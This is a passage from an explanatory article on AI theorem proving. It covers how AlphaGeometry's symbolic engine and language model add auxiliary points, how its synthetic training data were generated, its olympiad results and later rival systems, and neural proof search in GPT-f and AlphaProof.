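The first two equations have the same right-hand side, so s(AH) − s(AC) = s(BC) − s(BE). Rearranging gives s(AH) − s(BC) = s(AC) − s(BE), which is −90° by the third equation. Turning a line by 180° does not change its direction, so differences of −90° and 90° are equivalent, and AH is perpendicular to BC.

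The program makes such deductions by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. An example from Trinh and colleagues starts from three equations, shown here on the right. Moving everything in them to one side gives a table of coefficients with one row per equation:

```
 a     b     c     d     e
 1    −2     1     0     0        from a − b = b − c
−1     0    −1     2     0        from d − c = a − d
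 0     1    −2     0     1        from b − c = c − e
```

Adding multiples of rows to one another and rescaling them turns this into:

```
 a     b     c     d     e
 1     0     0    −1.5   0.5      a = 1.5d − 0.5e
 0     1     0    −1     0        b = d
 0     0     1    −0.5  −0.5      c = 0.5d + 0.5e
```

The middle row is a new fact, b = d. If the letters are positions on a number line, the first input puts b halfway between a and c, and the second puts d there too. The third input isn't needed. The program also looks for new equalities between differences, such as a − b = c − d, by trying every combination of variables.

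Taking logarithms makes ratios fit the same scheme, because it turns division into subtraction. For example, AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. For distances, the variables are the positions of points along lines. Extra columns hold constants, so the program can also use a right angle or a ratio of 5 to 12.

This algebra is much weaker than Wu's because it is linear. It cannot express Pythagoras' theorem, for example, which adds squares of lengths and so is not linear in the lengths or in their logarithms. But elimination on linear equations is fast, and each result is a statement about angles, ratios or distances that can be used directly in a readable proof.

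### Running to closure

AlphaGeometry's symbolic deduction engine consists of these two components and alternates between them. If the rules establish that AB and CD are parallel, the engine adds a row for s(AB) − s(CD) = 0 to the table. Elimination may then show that two angles are equal, which lets the engine use a rule to find another circle. This continues until neither component produces anything new. The result is the deduction closure, which is everything the engine can deduce from the starting facts. Trinh and colleagues report that computing the closure typically takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

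A later engine by Chervonyi and colleagues cut the average time on 25 IMO problems from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. One slow step had been the search for similar triangles, where doubling the number of points multiplied the work by 256 in the worst case. The new engine computes a description of each triangle's shape and looks for repeats, so doubling the points multiplies the number of triangles to describe by only about eight. Most of the remaining speedup came from rewriting the elimination code in a faster programming language.

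The engine cannot add new points to a diagram, however fast it runs. Each rule's conclusion involves only points in its premises, and elimination only rearranges existing variables, so every point in the closure is already in the diagram. In the altitude example, A, B, C and H are enough to state the theorem, but without E and F there are no circles to find, and the engine stops before it reaches the goal. Extra points such as E and F are auxiliary constructions, like the number n! + 1 in the proof about primes.

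A coordinate proof of the same theorem needs no extra points. If B is at (0, 0), C at (a, 0), A at (b, c) and H at (x, y), the two known altitudes give x(b − a) + yc = 0 and (x − a)b + yc = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves a(b − x) = 0, so x = b. H is therefore directly above or below A, and AH is perpendicular to BC.

Sometimes the missing point is in the same place as a point already in the diagram. Suppose X is where lines l and m cross, and the goal is to prove that X is on a certain circle. Chervonyi and colleagues note that it may be much easier to define a new point X′ where l crosses the circle and prove that X′ is on m. Since l and m cross only once, X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle. AlphaGeometry's original engine could not do this, because it did not allow two names for one point.

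Chou, Gao and Zhang's program could add points and start again. To keep the number of points finite, it never built a new point from one it had added earlier. Chou's group later supplied 18 templates for useful constructions. One applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. Templates like this cover only the constructions their designers thought of and could write as rules.

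## How AlphaGeometry learns to add points to a diagram

AlphaGeometry uses a language model, instead of hand-written templates, to propose extra points for a diagram. The model learned to do this from about 100 million theorems that a program generated from random diagrams. Its training used no problems or proofs written by people.

### What makes a construction auxiliary

*GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an auxiliary construction as a step needed to prove a problem's conclusion but not to state the problem. Trinh and colleagues explain the idea with the simple theorem that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, its angles at B and C are equal. Chervonyi and colleagues write the theorem's goal in AlphaGeometry's language as `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

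In the illustration, the engine deduces everything it can from the premises without reaching the goal. The language model then adds a point that the theorem does not mention, the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share the side AD. Angle ABD therefore equals angle ACD. Because D is on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the engine's rules. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) lists the isosceles theorem among the rules of its rebuilt version of the engine, which therefore doesn't need the midpoint. The GenesisGeo engine has a rule for the theorem that a triangle's altitudes meet at one point, while AlphaGeometry's engine needs an extra point to prove it. So the model has to learn which points are useful to its particular engine.

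### Turning random diagrams into problems

Few human proofs exist in a language like this one, so Trinh and colleagues created their own training examples. They started with diagrams that already contained many points, had the engine prove whatever it could, and then worked out which points were not needed to state each theorem.

A program builds each diagram one object at a time, choosing at random from a list of constructions. It might add a point on a line, the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle, or a point X that makes angle ABX a given size. Adding objects in order avoids contradictory premises, which could easily arise if the program picked many conditions at once. Suppose it happens to draw this:

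```
triangle ABC
H, with BH ⟂ AC and CH ⟂ AB
E, where BH meets AC
F, where CH meets AB
M, the midpoint of AB
```

The engine computes the deduction closure of the diagram, which includes AH ⟂ BC, the altitude theorem. The engine also links each deduced fact to the facts used to derive it. Traceback follows these links from a conclusion back to its premises. The circle proof of the altitude theorem uses every listed point except M, so traceback drops M.

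The last step is to separate the problem from its proof. The conclusion mentions only A, B, C and H, and nobody needs E or F to construct those four. The program therefore moves E and F from the premises to the start of the proof:

```
Premises:  triangle ABC; H, with BH ⟂ AC and CH ⟂ AB
Goal:      AH ⟂ BC
Proof:     construct E, where BH meets AC
           construct F, where CH meets AB
           ... deductions ...
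```

Trinh and colleagues use the term "dependency difference" for what the proof needs but the objects in the conclusion do not. Because a language model learns to continue a text, moving E and F from the premises into the proof teaches it to introduce such points when it has only the premises and the goal. If they stayed in the premises, it would only learn to reason about points that the problem supplies. The program can produce these examples without searching for clever constructions because it draws the points first and finds the problem afterwards.

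### Keeping useless points out of the training data

This only works if the proofs contain no unnecessary points. Suppose the engine has proved a = b and b = c, and has also proved a = c directly. A proof that goes through b would include any points needed for b, even though the direct proof doesn't use them. To avoid this, traceback stores the equalities as a network and finds the shortest path from a to c. For points on a shared line or circle, there is no known fast method for finding the smallest set of supporting facts, so the program uses a good approximation.

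For algebra, traceback looks for the smallest combination of known equations that gives the new one. The earlier example of Gaussian elimination used the equations a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. Adding the first two and rearranging gives 2b = 2d, so traceback links b = d to those two equations only.

Even if every step uses as few facts as possible, the whole proof can contain points it doesn't need. Trinh and colleagues found many examples whose constructions had little to do with the argument. Their program therefore tries discarding each subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine each time, and keeps the smallest proof that works. In the altitude example, the proof by circles uses both E and F, but AlphaGeometry's engine can also prove the theorem from E alone, using similar triangles, so pruning would remove one of the two points.

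Without pruning, the model would learn to imitate unnecessary constructions and would waste much of its search on them. AlphaGeometry also prunes each proof it finds when solving a new problem.

Checking every subset quickly becomes too slow. Ten auxiliary points have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. AlphaGeometry2 instead goes through the points once, starting with those that no other point depends on, and discards each one if the engine can still complete the proof without it. Twenty points take twenty checks. Chervonyi and colleagues note that every remaining point is necessary, but the set may not be the smallest possible. If P alone would be enough, and so would Q and R together, the program might discard P first and then have to keep both Q and R.

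### How much data this produced

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. Their program ran on 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours and produced about 500 million examples. It rewrote these in a standard form to find and remove duplicates, which left 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs include at least one auxiliary construction.

Most of the training proofs are short, and only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on its olympiad test problems, although the longest has 247 steps. None of the 30 test problems appeared in the training data, so the model is unlikely to have memorized their solutions. The data did include nearly 20 problems from an older collection of well-known and moderately difficult theorems, which shows that random sampling can rediscover known theorems.

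The computation took 7.2 million worker-hours, or about 48 minutes for each example with an auxiliary construction. Generating such examples now takes much less computation. For GenesisGeo, Zhu and colleagues generated a million problems that need auxiliary constructions, using 50 processor threads for 28 hours, or about five seconds of thread time per problem. Their engine is roughly 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and they speed up pruning by checking problems with the same premises together. The projects also sample and filter problems differently, so the comparison is only rough. About 90% of the GenesisGeo problems need just one auxiliary point, so a model has relatively few examples of longer constructions to learn from.

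Another system, TongGeometry, produced 6 billion problems from more than 100 million diagrams, according to Duan and colleagues. Chervonyi and colleagues note that TongGeometry uses existing problems written by people to guide its data generation. They prefer random diagrams because these avoid the risk of training on test problems and may lead to theorems people have not considered.

The same method could work outside geometry. Trinh and colleagues list four requirements: a formal description of the subject's objects, a way to sample premises, an engine that deduces consequences, and traceback for that engine. Geometry is unusually convenient because its engine always finishes. A program that tried to deduce everything about the whole numbers would never finish, so someone would have to decide where to stop it. Its random premises would also have to include n! + 1 before it could produce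 an example with that number as the missing construction.

### The language model

AlphaGeometry's language model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It has 151 million parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch, so it never learned ordinary English. Its vocabulary has 757 entries, while general-purpose language models may have about 300,000. The model can handle texts of up to 1,024 vocabulary items, but more than 90% of the training examples have fewer than 200 items.

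The model first trained on all 100 million proofs, most of which contain only deductions. It then trained further on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions, to concentrate on the part of a proof it would have to supply. Although the engine handles all the deductions when AlphaGeometry solves a problem, training on them helps the model learn what to add, because they show what the engine can do with a given set of points.

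### Solving a new problem

AlphaGeometry first runs the engine on the original diagram. If the engine doesn't reach the goal, the language model takes the problem as input and generates a construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine adds the new point to the diagram and runs again. If that also fails, the model takes the problem and the points added so far and generates another construction.

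The released program includes the altitude theorem as an example. It calls the meeting point of the two known altitudes D rather than H, because the training problems name their points in alphabetical order. In the program's language, `on_tline d b a c` puts D on the line through B perpendicular to AC, and a second condition of the same kind puts it on the line through C perpendicular to AB. The engine fails on its own, as expected. With the search limited to two proposals, the model suggests:

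```
e = on_line e a c, on_line e b d             score −1.10
e = eqdistance e c a b, eqdistance e b a c   score −1.19
```

The first proposal puts E where AC meets BD, at the foot of the altitude from B. The second puts E where CE = AB and BE = AC. The program tries the first because it has the higher score, and the engine then proves the theorem in a fraction of a second. It shows that triangles ABE and DCE are similar, then uses the resulting ratios to show that triangles BCE and ADE are similar too. Their equal angles imply that AD ⟂ BC.

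Harder problems need many more attempts, so AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions at once. In the full system, the model writes 32 possible constructions for each diagram. If none leads to a proof, the program keeps up to 512 of the highest-scoring new diagrams and extends those in the next round. The first round tries up to 32 diagrams, the second up to 1,024, and each later round up to 16,384. The search stops after 16 rounds. Trinh and colleagues used four graphics processors to run the model for each problem, and a pool of 10,000 CPU workers to run the engine on all 30 test problems.

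A bad proposal cannot cause AlphaGeometry to accept a false theorem. Adding a point to a diagram doesn't change the existing points, so anything the engine correctly proves about them remains true without the new point. If the new point doesn't help, the program has only wasted some time.

The proof still depends on the engine's rules being correct. Sicca and colleagues found that some of these rules are written into the engine's code but missing from its published rule file, so the rules are harder to inspect than they may appear.

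### What AlphaGeometry2 changed

AlphaGeometry2 divides the work between model and engine in the same way, but improves almost every part. Its language can express problems about finding the value of an angle or ratio, as well as linear equations such as AB + CD = EF. Chervonyi and colleagues report that, with these and other additions, the language can express 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%.

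One addition covers problems about movement, such as proving that a point stays on a fixed line while another point moves. To generate examples, the program records which points each point's position depends on. Suppose moving X moves C but not A or B, and the engine proves that A, B and C are on one line. Then C must stay on the fixed line AB as X moves. This gives a new problem about the path of C. A and B are auxiliary constructions because the problem doesn't have to mention them.

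AlphaGeometry2 also accepts problems whose diagrams are difficult to draw. The original language defined each point by at most two conditions, such as the two lines it lies on, so the program could place the points in order. But if a problem says that the inscribed circle of triangle ABC has centre I and that IA is twice IB, the triangle has to have the right shape from the start. AlphaGeometry2 guesses coordinates and adjusts them numerically until all the conditions hold. This method found diagrams for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

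The new engine is over 300 times faster, which made it practical to use larger diagrams and generate about 300 million theorems. Half of them include auxiliary constructions, compared with 9% before. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the new training data as an order of magnitude larger. The total number of theorems only tripled, but the number with auxiliary constructions grew from 9 million to roughly 150 million. Some proofs are ten times as long as before.

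The language models now build on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and have up to 3.3 billion parameters. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of them from scratch on geometry, started others from models already trained on mathematics in ordinary language, and gave a third group pictures of the diagrams. They found that these models suggest somewhat different points, so AlphaGeometry2 uses several together. None was trained with reinforcement learning, so they do not improve from their own successes and failures on new problems.

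The models also receive more information before they propose a point. AlphaGeometry's model only had the problem and the points added so far. AlphaGeometry2 adds three lists:

- facts that the engine can prove from the premises
- further facts that it could prove if the goal were true
- remaining facts that appear true from measurements of the diagram

In the altitude problem, the second list would include the fact that AH and BH meet at the same angle as BC and AC. The engine can deduce this if it assumes AH ⟂ BC, but not from the premises alone. Proving it without that assumption would complete the proof, so it is another possible target for the model.

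AlphaGeometry2 also changed the search by running several kinds of beam search at the same time. They differ in whether they add one point per step or several, and in whether they go through many rounds with few diagrams or few rounds with many. Another kind makes the model start its proposals with different relations, such as equal lengths or perpendicular lines, so that it doesn't keep suggesting the same sort of point.

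These searches store the facts they prove about the original problem in a shared database. Suppose one search adds a point P and uses it to prove that two angles in the original diagram are equal, but still cannot reach the goal. Another search that added Q instead can then use the equality without adding P or repeating the argument. Two constructions can therefore contribute to the same proof even if no single search finds both. The database excludes facts about P itself, because a search without P could not use them.

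Many hard problems still need only one well-chosen extra point. In Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, triangle ABC has an inscribed circle with centre I, and L is the midpoint of AB. AlphaGeometry2 added a point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle. The midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, so L is the same distance from A, B and E. The new point also creates several pairs of similar triangles, which connect L to the angles in the statement to be proved.

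Google DeepMind released the code and trained model for AlphaGeometry, but for AlphaGeometry2 it released only the engine and some worked examples. Outside researchers can therefore check what the new engine proves from a given set of points, but they cannot rerun the search that chose those points.

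## What AlphaGeometry achieved and what explains it

In January 2024, Trinh and colleagues reported that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The best earlier method solved 10, and the average gold medalist scored the equivalent of 25.9. The most novel part of the system was the language model that proposes extra points to add to the diagram, but later programs have matched or beaten AlphaGeometry's score without a language model.

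### The test set and the human average

The 30 problems form a test set called IMO-AG-30. Trinh and colleagues took the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, left out combinatorial ones, and kept the 75% that AlphaGeometry's language could express. They split three of these in two, so the 30 come from 27 contest problems, as Sicca and colleagues point out.

Translating a problem into AlphaGeometry's language can change what has to be proved. In Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, contestants had to prove that a certain point P is on side BC of a triangle. AlphaGeometry only had to prove that P is on the line BC, which extends beyond the side, because its language cannot express that one point is between two others. When the program traced its proof back to the premises, it found that the proof never used the premise that another point, O, is the midpoint of BC. AlphaGeometry had therefore proved something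 more general than the translated problem, but it had not proved that P is between B and C, as the contest required.

Trinh and colleagues calculated the human averages by converting contest marks into fractions of a problem, so 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57. Over the 30 problems, this gives an average of 25.9 for gold medalists, 22.9 for silver, 19.3 for bronze and 15.2 for all contestants. The gold average is about six points out of seven per problem.

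AlphaGeometry and human contestants can be compared only roughly. Partial credit helps the contestants, since AlphaGeometry gets nothing for an incomplete proof. Most other differences help the program. People translated the problems for AlphaGeometry, while contestants work from the original wording. Contestants also have four and a half hours for three problems, usually from different areas of mathematics. AlphaGeometry needs 246 processor cores and four graphics processors to solve each problem in under 90 minutes.

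The choice of problems matters even more, because AlphaGeometry is close to gold-medal level on the selected problems but at bronze level on all of them. Chervonyi and colleagues later took all 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those that AlphaGeometry's language cannot express, and split them into 50. AlphaGeometry solved 27, while the average bronze medalist scores 27.1 and the average gold medalist 40.9.

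### AlphaGeometry's results

Trinh and colleagues ran several older methods on the 30 problems. Wu's method solved ten, with up to 48 hours per problem, and Gröbner bases solved four. The deductive database solved seven. Adding algebraic reasoning about angles, ratios and distances doubled that to 14, and adding hand-written templates from Chou's group for constructing extra points brought it to 18. The version with templates ran on 250 processors for an hour and a half, to match the computation available to AlphaGeometry.

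Replacing the templates with the trained language model raised the score to 25. When GPT-4, a general-purpose model, proposed the points instead, the system solved 15 problems, only one more than the engine did alone.

AlphaGeometry still did well with less training or search. It solved 23 problems without the final training on proofs with auxiliary constructions, and 21 without the earlier training on all 100 million proofs. It also solved 21 when trained on a fifth of the data, when it kept 8 diagrams per round instead of 512, or when it stopped after two rounds instead of 16. About 21 of the problems seem solvable with much less training or search, and the full system solved only four more.

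AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of a larger set of 231 textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and well-known theorems. The engine with hand-written templates solved 92.2% and Wu's method 75%, so the language model made less difference on these mostly easier problems.

A coach of the US olympiad team graded AlphaGeometry's solutions for 2000 and 2015, the two years in which it solved both geometry problems. The coach recommended full marks, which would have given it 14 out of 42 points in each year, enough for a medal.

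The grading did not cover the other years, and Duan and colleagues found a gap in one of the ungraded proofs, the published proof of Problem 1 from 2020. One step uses the equalities ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE and treats ∠ONM and ∠ONE as the same angle. They are the same if M, N and E are on one line, but the proof never establishes this. The theorem is true, but because of the gap Duan and colleagues count 24 solved problems instead of 25. They suspect a programming mistake. AlphaGeometry has no small, separate checker like Lean's kernel, so a mistake in the engine can end up in a finished proof.

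### AlphaGeometry2 and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaGeometry2 solved all of IMO-AG-30 and 42 of the larger set of 50, slightly more than the average gold medalist. Its engine alone solved 16 of the 50. Adding a single search of the kind used in the original AlphaGeometry raised this to 38, and running several searches and models together raised it to 42.

AlphaGeometry2's language cannot express six of the eight problems it failed to solve, because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The other two, Problem 6 from 2018 and Problem 6 from 2023, involve advanced techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. Chervonyi and colleagues think AlphaGeometry2 could in theory solve both without these techniques, but it would need longer proofs and more extra points.

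Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on 30 of the hardest problems that the IMO had shortlisted but never used, and it solved 20. One of the 20 starts with a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. X, Y and Z are the centres of the inscribed circles of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The task is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, so is ABC. As far as the researchers know, people had solved this only by computation or by an indirect argument with inequalities. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points to the diagram and proved the result by comparing angles and ratios.

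At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds and received all seven points. It was part of Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry, which scored 28 points. The other 21 came from a separate system, AlphaProof. In 2025, a version that used Gemini to translate the problem went from the original wording to a proof in 20 seconds. Translation is less reliable than the prover. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 earlier IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's formal language can express.

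### Whether the language model was decisive

Doubts about the language model's importance began with results from older methods. Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method and solved 15 of the 30 problems, compared with the ten reported in the AlphaGeometry paper, even though their software could not express four of them. Both groups used versions of the same program, Java Geometry Expert, so the difference probably comes from the translations or the software version. Sinha and colleagues then combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine, counting a problem as solved if either could prove it. The combination solved 21 problems on a laptop, with five minutes per problem, although neither method adds points to the diagram.

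Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, so the two systems together solved 27. Some problems in the set need extra points only because of the limits of AlphaGeometry's engine.

Duan and colleagues kept AlphaGeometry's general approach but replaced the language model with random choice. Their program adds random points to the diagram in six rounds, runs the engine, and starts again with different points if that fails. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem and no graphics processor, it solved 25 of the 30 problems, compared with 15 for their engine alone.

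They then wrote a simple rule for choosing better points. The program calculates coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. For example, if a triangle's altitudes meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so that midpoint is a candidate. The program picks some of these candidates at random and adds some completely random constructions. This method, called HAGeo, solved 28 problems, and an IMO gold medalist checked the proofs.

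Random points probably work so well because a problem can have many proofs, and unnecessary points only take extra time. Trinh and colleagues had compared their language model against adding no points and against using a fixed list of templates. Random points are a better baseline because they measure what a system gains just by trying many constructions.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7, given by users of a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. The table shows how many problems each method solved:

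| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

Duan and colleagues changed several things besides the source of the suggestions, so these results do not show that random suggestions work at least as well as the language model's. Their engine is about 24 times faster, averaging 1.75 seconds on IMO-AG-30 compared with 42.8 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. Like AlphaGeometry2's engine, it also allows two names for the same point. Their formal language describes lines and circles directly, while AlphaGeometry's describes only points, so the two systems choose from different constructions.

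AlphaGeometry also ran with a much smaller search on the 409 problems. To fit a 64-core machine and a 90-minute limit, Duan and colleagues had it keep 16 diagrams per round and try 64 suggestions for each, over eight rounds. That allows about 7,200 diagrams per problem, compared with about 230,000 in the original set-up. They also stopped each engine run after 60 seconds, which handicaps a slow engine more. They did not test AlphaGeometry's language model with the new engine, which would settle the matter.

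Comparing random points with HAGeo better isolates the effect of choosing points, because both use the same engine. With 8,192 attempts, random points solved 218 of the 409 problems and HAGeo solved 287. Choosing good points therefore matters, but a hand-written rule can do much of the choosing.

The best evidence for neural networks comes from TongGeometry, a system introduced in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024). One model suggests constructions, and another estimates how many steps remain. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, taking at most 38 minutes per problem on a computer with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Its engine alone solved 18 problems, adding the first model raised the total to 28, and adding the second raised it to 30.

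Zhang and colleagues also tested a wider set of 225 olympiad problems. TongGeometry solved 183 of them, or 101 with its engine alone, while AlphaGeometry solved 102, or 74 with its engine alone. The problems come from the same pool that guided TongGeometry's data generation, which may have given it an advantage even though none of them was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing their engine with random points, so some of the improvement from 101 to 183 could come from adding any points at all.

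Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2's models on 26 IMO problems that need extra points. When the models gave only their single most likely answer, they solved two. With 32 varied answers per problem and no further search, they solved nine. Thirty-two is far fewer than the thousands of attempts allowed when points are chosen at random, which suggests that the models had learned something useful. But their most likely answer was usually wrong, so the search matters too.

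After only 250 training steps, one AlphaGeometry2 model solved 27 of the 50 problems with its engine and search, compared with 16 for the engine alone.

The system that Trinh and colleagues built depended on its language model, because nothing else they tried with that engine solved more than 18 problems. But a faster engine can match the system's score with random points, so the score doesn't require a language model. The model probably matters most when a proof needs many specific points, such as the 13 in the shortlist problem, because random choice is unlikely to find them all.

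AlphaGeometry relies heavily on an engine built for geometry, so systems like it may need substantial changes before they work in other areas of mathematics, as Ju and Dong (2026) note in *AI for Mathematics*.

### Newer systems and which scores still matter

Several newer systems have reached or passed AlphaGeometry2's results. Seed-Geometry, part of ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025), solved 43 of the 50 IMO problems and 22 of 39 hard shortlist problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 19 of the shortlist problems but had not attempted some of the others. Seed-Geometry also solved the 2025 IMO geometry problem in two seconds, after a person had translated it.

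*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, which solved 44 of the 50 problems. It uses a general language model with 32 billion parameters. The model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate statement for a symbolic engine to prove. It uses the result to choose its next step, and takes up to 200 steps per attempt. A problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds.

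The intermediate statements mattered. When Zhao and colleagues limited the model to adding points, it did significantly worse. InternGeometry also solved the two problems that AlphaGeometry2 had tried and failed to solve.

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that they used 13,000 training examples, against 300 million for AlphaGeometry2. This comparison leaves out what the general model had already learned, which may include published solutions to old IMO problems. InternGeometry also solved the 2025 problem, whose solution is less likely to have been in the general model's training data.

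*Euclid-Omni* (2026) likewise starts from a model already trained on mathematics. After further training on 100,000 generated problems, it solved 22 of the 30 IMO problems and 223 of the 231 easier ones. When GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested points without special training, the gains were small and came mostly on problems that needed at most one point.

In these studies, OpenAI's general language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview solved none of the 30 problems when working without a geometry engine. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

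IMO-AG-30 no longer distinguishes between strong systems. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry both solve all 30 problems, and a method that adds points at random solves 25. The set is also too small for differences of two or three problems to mean much. If a system solves 85% of problems like these, its score on 30 of them will typically vary by about two in either direction by chance.

The larger IMO set also leaves little room for improvement. Between them, AlphaGeometry2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry have solved 45 of the 50 problems, and the other five mostly test whether a system's formal language and engine can handle them at all. Recent contest problems are not much better as a test, since HAGeo solved those from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each without a neural network.

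A neural network and a hand-written rule perform about equally well on the full set of 409 problems. GenesisGeo, the system from Zhu and colleagues, solved 278 with a model that also takes the diagram as input, and HAGeo, which uses the hand-written rule, solved 287. The harder problems are still useful as a test. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher for difficulty, HAGeo solved only nine and adding random points solved three, even with 8,192 attempts each.

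## Neural networks that guide proof search in general mathematics

AlphaGeometry's language model only has to suggest points, because an engine built for geometry handles the deductions. Mathematics as a whole has no engine like that, so systems for general mathematics use a neural network to propose the proof steps. A proof assistant runs each step and rejects the ones that fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the 2024 IMO, works this way.

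### Learning from successful proofs

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes an early example, OpenAI's GPT-f. It works in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is to fill in the variables of a known theorem. For instance, a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but it doesn't determine B. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1 for B. Classical provers have trouble finding such terms, as with n! + 1 in the theorem about primes. Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model could simply write them.

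For each goal, GPT-f samples 32 possible steps. Metamath's checker discards the invalid ones and applies the rest, which produces new goals. GPT-f then works on the goal that its model reached with the most confidence, and repeats the process until it has a proof or has worked on 128 goals.

Polu and Sutskever added the proofs GPT-f found to its training data and repeated the process. They also trained the model to predict whether a goal would be proved, and used this prediction to choose which goal to work on next. Two rounds raised the success rate from 42.6% to 47.2%. Without the prediction, the new proofs raised it only to 43.2%. With longer searches and more attempts, GPT-f proved 56.2% of a set of theorems it had not trained on, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community also accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into the library because they were shorter than the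 existing ones.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, ran this cycle continuously, with some computers searching for proofs while others trained the network on the results. They point out that a weak move in chess doesn't necessarily lose the game, but a bad tactic often leaves an unprovable goal, and the search can waste much of its time on that goal. Their network therefore estimates the probability that each goal can be proved. If a tactic leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, the program multiplies the estimates to give the tactic a value of 0.45. Without these estimates, the success rate on unseen Metamath theorems fell from 57.4% to 52.2%.

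Lample and colleagues also tested their system in Lean on miniF2F, a collection of 488 formal problems from school mathematics, competitions and undergraduate courses. It proved 41% of the problems in the test set, which is half of the collection, within 64 attempts per problem.

### States, actions and rewards in AlphaProof

AlphaProof is based on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe theorem proving in similar terms:

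- The state is Lean's proof state.
- An action is a tactic, written as text.
- The reward is −1 for each tactic.

An attempt ends when Lean has a complete proof or the program runs out of time. The return from a state is the sum of all later rewards, so a state that needs five more tactics has a return of −5, and the shortest proof has the highest return.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests tactics and estimates the return. Hubert and colleagues give the example `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)`, which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The tactic is ordinary text, so the network can write a term, such as n! + 1, that appears nowhere in the goal.

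Proofs that split into several goals need an extra rule. Lample and colleagues give the example of proving n + k ≤ m + k from the hypothesis n ≤ m, by induction on k:

```
n + k ≤ m + k                    induction: 1 tactic, leaves two goals
    n + 0 ≤ m + 0                1 tactic
    n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1,       2 tactics
      assuming n + k ≤ m + k
```

AlphaProof takes the worst return among the goals instead of adding them up, so the return measures the length of the proof's longest branch. Here the goals have returns of −1 and −2. The worse is −2, and the tactic that produced the goals contributes −1, so the whole proof has a return of −1 − 2 = −3, although it contains four tactics.

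This can change which tactic looks best. Suppose that two tactics each leave two goals:

| | Tactics needed for the two goals | Return by worst branch | Return by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic A | 2 and 9 | −10 | −12 |
| Tactic B | 6 and 7 | −8 | −14 |

Scoring by the sum favors tactic A, which leads to the shorter proof overall, while scoring by the worst branch favors tactic B. Hubert and colleagues chose the worst-branch rule because it encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty, rather than splitting off an easy part and leaving most of the work in one goal.

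### Searching for a proof

At each goal in its search tree, AlphaProof needs only one tactic that works. If that tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof has to prove them all. Separating these goals lets it work on each one independently and keep the proofs it has already found.

Some goals can't be proved separately. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 7 would satisfy the first inequality but not the second, so a program has to treat the two as a single state until it has chosen m.

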